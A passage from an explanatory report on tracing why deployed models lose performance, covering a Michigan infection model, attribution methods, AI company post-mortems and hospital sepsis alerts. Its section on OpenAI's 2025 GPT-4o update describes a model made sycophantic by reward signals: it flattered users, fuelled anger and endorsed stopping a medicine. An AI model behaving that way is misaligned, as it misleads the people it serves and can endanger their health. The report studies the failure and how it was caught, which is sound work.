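A laboratory can do the same with a control sample. If the sample contains 4.0 units of lactate and the analyzer reports 3.2, the hospital has found the fault without running the model.

### The Michigan infection model

A hospital that kept no raw inputs can extract the same patients' data again from its archive, but staff will have corrected and completed many of those records in the meantime. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much difference this makes at University of Michigan Health, a hospital system with more than 1,000 beds.

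Ötles and colleagues built a model that estimates each inpatient's daily risk of catching *C. difficile*. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and it uses 8,070 yes-or-no features. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, using a research database that receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them. Daily predictions can't wait that long, so the team built a second pipeline that delivers current medications, vital signs and locations within eight hours.

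The model ran on this live pipeline from July 2020 to June 2021. Clinicians never saw the scores, so their reactions couldn't affect the outcomes. Later, the team extracted the same patients' data again through the research pipeline and ran the same model on it.

| Period | Pipeline | Hospital stays | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research | 25,341 | 0.778 (0.744–0.815) | 0.163 |
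| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research | 26,864 | 0.783 (0.755–0.815) | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live | 26,864 | 0.767 (0.737–0.801) | 0.189 |

AUROC fell by 0.011 in total, from 0.778 in the first row to 0.767 in the last, and the middle row splits that loss into two parts. The first two rows use the same pipeline in different years, so their difference measures the effect of time, meaning changes in patients and care. The last two rows use different pipelines on the same patients, so their difference measures the effect of the infrastructure.

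time: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

infrastructure: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

total: −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The change in time period raised the model's AUROC slightly, but the live pipeline lowered it by more. This was during the pandemic, when the hospital opened new COVID-19 wards and other departments emptied. Between the two years, 116 features changed significantly, most of them medications and locations. An investigator who relied on timing would surely have blamed the pandemic for any loss of performance, and would have been wrong about the AUROC.

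The result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no loss. Only 157 patients caught the infection in the first year and 188 in the second. The loss due to infrastructure was not statistically significant either.

Nearly all of the loss in calibration came from time rather than infrastructure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.186 − 0.163 = 0.023 because of time and by 0.189 − 0.186 = 0.003 because of infrastructure. The confidence interval for the total rise, 0.016 to 0.110, excludes zero. Ötles and colleagues state in their summary that the gap was mainly due to infrastructure, but that is true only for the AUROC.

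Both answers can be true, because the two measures respond to different problems. Fewer than 1% of the patients became infected, so the Brier score here is close to the average squared score of patients who stayed well. Its rise means those patients' scores went up, which matters if the hospital uses a fixed threshold. The share of flagged patients who became infected fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. The scores were far too high to read as probabilities in either year, since giving everyone a 0.7% risk would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. A hospital that ranks patients and treats the top 20 each day should look at the live pipeline first, while one that acts on every score above a fixed threshold has more reason to adjust the threshold or recalibrate.

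The design covers three of the four combinations that a full replay would include. There was no live pipeline in 2019, so nobody can know whether it would also have worsened the result by 0.016 that year.

#### What the feature swaps showed

Ötles and colleagues then looked for the source of the infrastructure loss by comparing each patient's highest score from each pipeline. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9, and only 46 stays had scores that differed by more than 0.5. A fault in the feed of admissions and transfers explained most of these differences. It had stopped the live model from running on 10 days that winter, and 41 of the 46 stays included many of those days.

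Comparing the features directly was less helpful because it turned up thousands of mismatches without showing which ones mattered. Of the 8,070 features, 77% differed between the pipelines at least once, although only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

So the team replaced one group of live features at a time with the research version and recalculated the AUROC for July to December 2020, when the live model scored 0.769.

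| Features taken from the research pipeline | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations within the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Past diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Past medications stand out, even though a patient's history shouldn't change. The live pipeline had to assemble each 90-day history from two sources, since the most recent weeks might not have reached the research database. It also relied on codes that mark which earlier visits were hospital stays, and staff sometimes revise those codes. The smaller changes may be noise, because Ötles and colleagues give no margins of error for the swaps and the data cover less than half the year.

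The location differences came from a true pipeline fault. The record system sent the same information to both pipelines, which processed it inconsistently, and the remedy is to use the same code for both. Other differences arose without any mistake, because doctors change the end dates of prescriptions and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The team therefore relied less on entries that change, and replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel, with records of the doses that patients received.

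Replaying a model on archived data can mislead an investigator if the data have been tidied since the model ran live. In Michigan, such a replay would have given an AUROC of 0.783 for a year in which the live model's AUROC was 0.767. An investigator who assumed the archive matched the live inputs might have concluded that the model had been working normally and that the alarm was false. Ötles and colleagues argue that hospitals need a way to recover the database as it was at any given moment. They studied one model at one hospital, so the gap may well be larger or smaller elsewhere.

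### Dividing the loss between causes

The Michigan calculation changes the year first and the pipeline second. The order doesn't matter if the two effects add up, but it can matter a great deal if they interact. In the third replay pattern, where new data exposed a bug, changing the software first causes no loss, and then changing the data causes a loss of 0.10. Changing the data first causes a loss of 0.01, and then changing the software adds 0.09. The first order therefore attributes the whole loss to the data, while the second attributes 90% of it to the software.

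Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, settle this by averaging over every possible order. In the original setting, players earn a sum together and want to divide it fairly. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the idea to a model's loss of performance. If there are *n* possible causes, the share of cause *d* is

Attr(*d*) = (1/*n*) Σ [Val(*C* and *d*) − Val(*C*)] / (number of sets the size of *C*)

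The sum covers every set *C* of the other causes, including the empty set, and Val(*C*) is the change in performance when only the causes in *C* have changed. The number of sets counts only those that leave out *d*. With two causes, the formula is just the average of the two orders. For the third pattern:

software: (0 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.045

data: (0.10 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.055

The shares add up to the full loss of 0.10, as Shapley values always do. A cause that never affects performance gets a share of zero, and one that improves it gets a share with the opposite sign.

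| Replay pattern | Share for software | Share for data | AUROC regained with the old software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mainly a bug | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A bug exposed by new data | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the data get the larger share of the loss, yet restoring the old software recovers nearly all of it. The formula splits the joint effect equally because neither cause would have done much harm alone. That may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but it is a poor guide to repairs. Although undoing the change in the data would recover the full 0.10, the hospital cannot bring back last year's patients and devices. When a replay is possible, it is better to show a governance board the gain from each available repair than these shares.

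The causes that Zhang and colleagues consider are distributions, such as the mix of ages or the range of vital signs at a given age. They did not compare software versions. They use importance weighting to estimate each combination of changed and unchanged distributions, because nobody can observe a hospital where only the ages have changed.

In one test, the researchers deliberately removed many older patients from the data of four hospitals in the American Midwest, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths in intensive care, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The Brier score was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method had detected the change they made, but they had no known answer to check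 its results against for the other 70% of the loss.

The method also needs a correct diagram of what causes what. Zhang and colleagues show that the same data and the same loss can require opposite attributions, depending on the diagram. All of the loss should be attributed to *X* if *X* causes *Y* and the distribution of *X* has shifted, but to *Y* if *Y* causes *X* and the distribution of *Y* has shifted. You can't generally tell from the data alone which is right. The method also assumes that every value in the new data could have occurred in the old. A bug that records lactate in different units would break that assumption, since no reweighting of old patients can produce values that none of them had.

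The diagram also contains only recorded variables, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity Leest and colleagues describe between a change in the patients and a change in the pipeline. If the analyzer reads low, the method could correctly trace the loss to lactate without showing whether the patients or the analyzer had changed. Zhang and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and recommend further evaluation before anybody relies on it.

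### Three questions for a causal system map

The causal system maps that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2025 include the variables in the data, the state of the software, and facts about the outside world that the model never receives. The software's state covers details such as which model version ran, how old the stored values were and how many records failed to parse. Arrows show what affects what. When something shifts, investigators use an attribution method, possibly one based on Shapley values, to look for the variable that changed more than its causes can explain. They then work through three questions, which the sepsis alert can illustrate.

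The final outputs of the subsystems can help show which one is responsible and which team should investigate: features, scores and alerts. If the number of alerts has fallen but the scores look normal, the fault is probably in the threshold or the alert settings. If the scores have changed but the features haven't, the engineers who run the model should check whether the right version is running. If the features have changed, the team that maintains the data pipeline should investigate, though the cause may still lie outside the hospital's software.

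**Which component within that subsystem could have caused it?** A more detailed map shows each step between the laboratory's messages and the finished lactate feature. If the change coincides with a known fault, such as a spike in parsing errors, the team can stop searching. If one step's output has changed although every status check is normal, the team knows where to look but has to find the cause by hand. If the values had already changed when they entered the pipeline, the team looks for the cause outside it.

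**Could a real change explain it?** The last map covers the patients and their surroundings. If lactate levels have fallen because the emergency department is seeing younger patients, and the usual relation between age and lactate still holds, the shift has an outside explanation. The hospital then has to decide whether the change is temporary or requires a new model.

None of this has been tested yet. The paper by Leest and colleagues lists simulations and case studies as future work. A full map would need a record of how every prediction came about, from the first message to the final decision, but most current tools record only which tables or columns fed into which. Where keeping that record is impractical, Leest and colleagues suggest tracking summary statistics at each step. A hospital could also draw a rough map on a whiteboard and work through the questions by hand.

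The maps cannot settle one case, which Leest and colleagues label "Cannot Determine". In this case, the first values to enter the pipeline have shifted, but every internal check is normal and no outside factor on the map has changed enough to explain the shift. The cause may be a fault that no log covers, or a real change that nobody thought to include on the map. The analyzer that reads a fifth too low would fall into this case, and so would a new ambulance policy that brings in patients earlier in their illness. A control sample would reveal the analyzer's error, and somebody in the emergency department probably knows about the ambulance policy.

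## What have AI companies' published post-mortems found?

People decided on every rollback in this section, usually after users had complained, so these cases are weak evidence about automatic triggers. They are more useful for learning how engineers looked for a cause and how often their first guess was wrong.

Companies also choose what to publish. In 2026, Google withdrew an AI image generator from Google Earth a day after launching it. According to The Indian Express' *Google rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations*, Google blamed images that appeared to break its policies but did not say what kinds. OpenAI's first explanation of its best-known rollback was short, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much fuller one later the same week. Faults that no customer noticed may never be made public, so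 these accounts are not a reliable basis for estimating how common each cause is.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain of worse answers. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate faults in the software that serves the models.

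The earliest fault began on August 5, when the system started sending some short requests by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). This affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how the system spreads requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the system misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

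Some customers had repeated problems while others noticed none, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had reached the wrong server, the same person's follow-up requests usually went there too. As a result, customers' reports contradicted each other. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can easily affect a large share of people. A sepsis model that scores patients every hour gives each patient 72 scores in a three-day stay. If 0.8% of scores are faulty, independently of one another, 44% of those patients get at least one faulty score. A look-back should therefore count the patients affected rather than the faulty scores.

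The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. According to an earlier status notice quoted by Willison, a software rollout had degraded answers from another model, Opus 4.1, for 56.5 hours, and Anthropic had rolled it back for that model. The dates match those of the corrupted text, which continued in Sonnet 4 for about five days after the Opus 4.1 rollback. The first rollback probably reversed the right change but covered too few models.

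#### A bug hidden by an earlier repair

The third fault was the hardest to find. To choose each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, keeps the most likely ones, and picks from those at random. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the randomness setting was zero. They added a workaround, and later traced the problem to steps that calculated at different levels of numerical precision and so ranked different tokens highest.

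In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug caused a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens to return completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations.

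The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Replaying stored requests one at a time could easily have missed it, because the failure depended on how the live system grouped requests into batches. For a fault like this, a replay needs the same chips and batches as the original run.

#### Why the tests and the engineers missed it

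Anthropic already tested new versions with benchmarks and spot checks and released them to a small group first, but it concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass the tests.

A benchmark can miss a bug that affects only a small share of requests. If a working model answers 80% of test questions correctly and every misrouted request fails, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the score to about 79.4%. Engineers would need at least 30,000 questions for each version to tell that drop from chance. Misrouting 16% of requests lowers the score to about 67%, and 100 questions for each version would probably be enough. Even then, the test works only if its questions pass through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

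Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. A hospital is better placed because it holds its own patients' records, but its vendor may face the same obstacle as Anthropic's engineers unless the contract says how the hospital can share records after an incident.

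Nor did anyone connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's routing change, which seemed too ordinary to matter.

#### Reversing a change without proof

Anthropic rolled back a change to the token-selection code for Haiku 3.5, a small model, on September 4, after observing the compiler bug in it. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, because users had reported problems that fitted the bug. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but rolled back the change on that model too as a precaution.

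That was a sensible decision, since being wrong would have done little harm. Engineers had also found that ranking tokens exactly was no longer much slower than approximating, and they switched to the exact method. The disadvantage is that nobody can now tell how much the bug harmed Sonnet 4. The routing error and the corrupted text also affected the model, so if its answers improved in September, any of the three repairs could have been responsible.

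### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again the following March, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic quickly confirmed that customers who used the models directly were unaffected, which narrowed the search to the software around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, only one of which was a bug in the ordinary sense.

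On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon began complaining that Claude felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible so people could choose more effort, but most users stayed with the default. It restored the higher setting on April 7.

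The bug began on March 26. Claude's earlier reasoning, including why it made each edit, normally stays in the conversation. To save money and time, engineers wrote code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the code deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored work, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

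Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce inside Anthropic. One changed how messages queued on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Engineers had a different version of the product from their customers, so they could use it without seeing the bug. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

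The last change, on April 16, added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. It set Claude a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, the word-limit line accounted for a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

| Change | Checks it passed | How Anthropic found the problem |
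|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Internal tests, which showed slightly worse answers and much shorter waits | Users complained and asked for the old default |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and use by staff | User reports, followed by more than a week of work to confirm the cause |
| Limit on answer length | Several weeks of internal testing, with no drop on the chosen evaluations | Removal of prompt lines, with a broader set of evaluations |

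The evidence against the prompt line is weaker than the evidence for the bug. When engineers test many lines on many evaluations, some scores will drop by chance, and Anthropic published neither the number of comparisons nor the margins of error. The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic didn't need to be certain, since it could easily remove the line and add it back later.

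Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code afterward. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single bug that engineers already knew about, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms such a review raises.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time.

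OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the last stage of training is reinforcement learning. Weighted reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

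To see how a change of weights can do this, suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weights (main signal, user ratings) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

With the new weights, training favors the flattering answer, even though the answers and their individual scores are the same as before.

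Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial's good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because user ratings, one of the measures in such trials, had also become a training signal. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on those ratings. An automatic trigger based on them would probably have kept the faulty version in place, or even selected it over the old one. A test needs at least one measure that the model was not trained to improve.

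By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about behavior block a launch, even when the numbers look good.

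### Training design as a third kind of cause

The suspected cause of the sycophancy was what the engineers had chosen to reward, not data drift or a code bug. As far as anyone has reported, the users had not changed and the training software worked as intended. Training design, meaning the choice of goals, reward signals and examples from which a model learns, is therefore a third possibility for an investigator to consider.

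A hospital model could fail in the same way. Suppose developers retrain a sepsis model to increase the share of alerts that nurses act on. The model might learn to alert mainly for patients who are obviously ill, because nurses nearly always act on those alerts. Its sensitivity would fall even though the code had no bug and the patient population had not changed. Retraining on newer data would not help unless developers also changed the goal.

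A replay would trace this fault to the new model file, but a bug in the training code could produce the same result. To tell whether the suspect training signal or a code bug was responsible, reviewers have to check whether the training ran as designed and then, if the budget allows, retrain the model without that signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no such experiment, so the explanation is likely but unproven.

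A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to training. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that no test score dropped sharply and no single change stood out, so the habit spread over several generations of models before anyone explained it.

Dividing the answers by personality provided the useful clue. Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Training for that personality had rewarded playful metaphors about creatures.

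Correcting one trait can also make another worse. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the model from August. Its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on a set of health questions, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the hardest of them. OpenAI published no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

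### An inquiry that missed a bug

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its programming tool, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault. The team blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behavior, some of which new features had encouraged.

That conclusion may well have been right, but the inquiry missed at least one bug. According to John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, the bug came from a security measure that first shipped on October 1, 2025. When Codex started another program, the measure removed settings that tell the program where to find its software libraries. The program could then load a different library and run far more slowly instead of stopping with an error. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and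 OpenAI merged a repair the next day.

The account is Fitch's own, and the bug slowed the tools around the model rather than changing the model's answers. Still, it took an outsider to find the bug, 99 days after release. An investigation that ends without finding a main cause should give people a way to send in new evidence.

### The cases side by side

Companies rarely say when they identified a cause, so the times below run from release to the first fix unless otherwise noted in the table.

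| Case | Symptom | First suspicion | Cause | Time to diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | Worse answers for some users | Normal variation in feedback | Routing error, made worse by a later change | 30 days | Corrected routing |
| Claude, corrupted text | Foreign characters and broken code | A software rollout | Wrong setting on TPU servers | 8 days | Rollback and a test for odd characters |
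| Claude, compiler bug | Inconsistent answers | Mismatched precision, a separate fault | Approximate ranking of tokens | 9 or 10 days | Rollback, then an exact method |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Less intelligent answers | Users didn't know about the setting | A product decision | 34 days | Old default restored |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | Normal variation in feedback | Code bug | 15 days | Corrected code |
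| Claude Code, length limit | Worse programming | None published | A line in the system prompt | 4 days | Line removed |
| ChatGPT, sycophancy | Flattery and bad advice | Odd tone and style | Probably the reward signals | 2 days to first fix; cause still provisional after 7 | Prompt change, then rollback |
| Codex, missing settings | Slow tools | None published | A security measure | 99 days to an outsider's report | Corrected code |

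How quickly companies identified a problem seems to have depended partly on how unusual the symptom was. Thai characters in an English answer are clearly an error, but a complaint that a model has become "less intelligent" could have many causes. The prompt line was a special case because engineers were already investigating when it was released.

None of these investigations identified data drift as a cause. This is partly because companies rarely roll back a model or apologize when it slowly becomes less suited to its users. Unlike a sepsis model, a general-purpose chatbot also doesn't depend on a fixed list of inputs. Drift's absence from the table is therefore no reason for a hospital to rule it out.

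Bad values can remain in storage after a fix, as they do in a sepsis model's stored features. In September 2023, a wrong setting at OpenAI degraded about a fifth of requests for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Customers often store embeddings for searches, so correcting the setting did not correct the embeddings they had already stored. OpenAI's *Degraded performance on the Embeddings API* (2023) advised customers to recompute all embeddings from the eight affected hours.

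### Fifteen years of outages at Google

Single cases can't show which causes are common, and studies that count many failures are rare. Papasian and Underwood studied almost 15 years of outages at Google and classified each one by whether machine learning was central to it and whether it arose from spreading work across many computers.

Huyen (2022), in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, reports that 60 of 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning. Many came from the software that schedules jobs, or from data pipelines that joined sources incorrectly or used the wrong data structures. The 60 therefore include what this report calls pipeline faults, such as incorrect joins, which feed a model wrong values.

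*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) gives slightly different figures for the same study, with 30% of outages "inherent to ML" and 40% inherent to distributed systems. Huyen's counts would leave up to 37.5% for machine learning. The difference may come from outages that were hard to classify, but most were ordinary software problems either way. McGlohon's examples of common problems include releases that nobody had validated properly and load-balancing problems, both of which also occurred at Anthropic.

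The study is six years old and covers one company's pipeline. Huyen expected the share of failures specific to machine learning to grow as the ordinary tools matured. A newer survey, *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), found something different. In it, 70% of participants had run into problems with a live system. The most frequent problem was poor outputs, which they attributed to drift, bad data and unusual cases that were new to the model.

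The two results are compatible, because a count of outages can miss wrong answers. The survey also records what people believed had gone wrong, and some of the drift they reported may have been faults nobody traced. Huyen warns that a large share of the apparent shifts on monitoring dashboards comes from internal errors, such as missing values filled in incorrectly or the wrong version of a model.

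## What happened when hospitals switched a model off?

Hospitals have published far fewer accounts of switching off a model than AI companies have. In the best-known hospital case, the suspected cause was a change in the patients rather than a software fault.

### The Michigan sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the weaker of the two versions that Wong and colleagues compared in 2026.

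Nurses were the first to notice that alerts had increased. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, recalls them reporting that the number of alerts "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

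The hospital's AI governing committee made the decision. One of its leaders co-wrote a letter about the case to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The letter attributes the spurious alerts to changes in the patients during the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before COVID-19, a fever in a hospital patient was a fair sign of bacterial infection, but by April 2020 it often meant a virus. This change would be a case of concept drift.

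The accounts don't fully agree. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused it. Neither paper reports what replaced the alerts, whether they resumed, or how patients with sepsis fared without them.

The hospital may not have lost much by switching the model off. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a pre-pandemic test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis later in their stay.

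### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues then checked whether the nurses' reports matched the number of alerts. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Boston and St. Louis, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the weeks to the first COVID-19 case and applied Michigan's alert threshold of 6 everywhere, counting at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows daily averages for all the hospitals combined.

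| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The rise was fairly consistent among larger hospitals and varied more among smaller ones. The rise appeared across four health systems, so a fault in Michigan's own software is unlikely to explain it.

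Canceled operations account for part of the change. People in hospital for planned surgery are usually less ill, so without them the share of patients with an alert goes up even if the number of alerts doesn't. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 21%, so more than half of the rise must have another explanation.

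### Sicker patients or a worse model?

Singh gives two possible reasons for the extra alerts. The patients who filled hospitals in the first wave were sicker than surgical patients, and the model may also have become less accurate on the new mix. An invented example shows why the number of alerts isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose that, of every 1,000 patients, 800 are stable and 200 are acutely ill. The model flags 5% of the stable patients and 30% of the acutely ill ones, which makes 100 alerts, 24 of them correct. The number of alerts then doubles. The "expected" column shows how many alerts there would be if the model still flagged the same share of each group.

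| What happened | Acutely ill patients | Alerts | Expected alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 100 | 100 | 24 (24%) |
| Patients are sicker | 600 | 200 | 200 | 62 (31%) |
| A virus causes 100 false alarms | 200 | 200 | 100 | 24 (12%) |
| Both, with 50 false alarms from the virus | 400 | 200 | 150 | 43 (22%) |

A larger share of alerts is correct if only the patients have changed, but the share falls by half if only the model's fit has changed. In the last row the two effects nearly cancel, so a hospital that tracked only the share of correct alerts might conclude nothing was wrong with the model.

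To separate the explanations, an analyst needs each patient's COVID-19 test result, a confirmed diagnosis, and a measure of how ill the patient is that doesn't depend on the model's score, such as the need for oxygen. The most useful comparison is between equally ill patients before and during the pandemic. If patients without COVID-19 trigger alerts at the old rate, but patients with it trigger far more and few of those alerts are correct, the model fits the new disease badly.

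Sepsis can follow any infection, so an alert for a COVID-19 patient with failing organs may count as correct. But Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial cause, so even an accurate alert could prompt the wrong treatment. Billing codes are a poor substitute for a clinical diagnosis. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a study in which new US billing rules nearly tripled the recorded rate of severe sepsis almost immediately.

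Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, and they write only that dataset shift, a mismatch between the training data and current data, "could have" caused the rise. This claim is more cautious and better supported than the one in the letter published four months earlier, although Singh is an author of both. The pandemic didn't degrade every model, even at the Michigan hospital, whose *C. difficile* model ranked patients about as well in the pandemic year as in the year before.

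Pausing the alerts was reasonable under either explanation, because the nurses could not respond to them all, but the next step depends more on the cause. If the patients are sicker, most of the alerts are worth having and the hospital may need more staff to answer them. If the model is flagging a viral infection as bacterial sepsis, it needs changing.

### Failures that interrupted nobody

Too many alerts will annoy somebody into reporting them. A model that misses patients can go on doing so for years.

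At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes. During the pandemic, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, according to a routine check described in KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. Ravi Parikh, lead author of the 2022 study that described the decline, said the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy.

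Checks like this are time-consuming. Stanford's chief data scientist told KFF Health News that auditing two models took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

#### A national risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million veterans for their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with the veterans' outcomes early in the following year. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate rose, which meant 18,288 more people were wrongly classed as high-risk.

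Most of that decline probably happened because fewer veterans were hospitalized or died, not because the algorithm got worse at ranking them. The score is a percentile, so about 10% of veterans are always in the top tenth, however healthy the population is. Over the same period, the share of all veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the algorithm had kept flagging 48% of those veterans, as it did at the start, that fall alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 14.4%.

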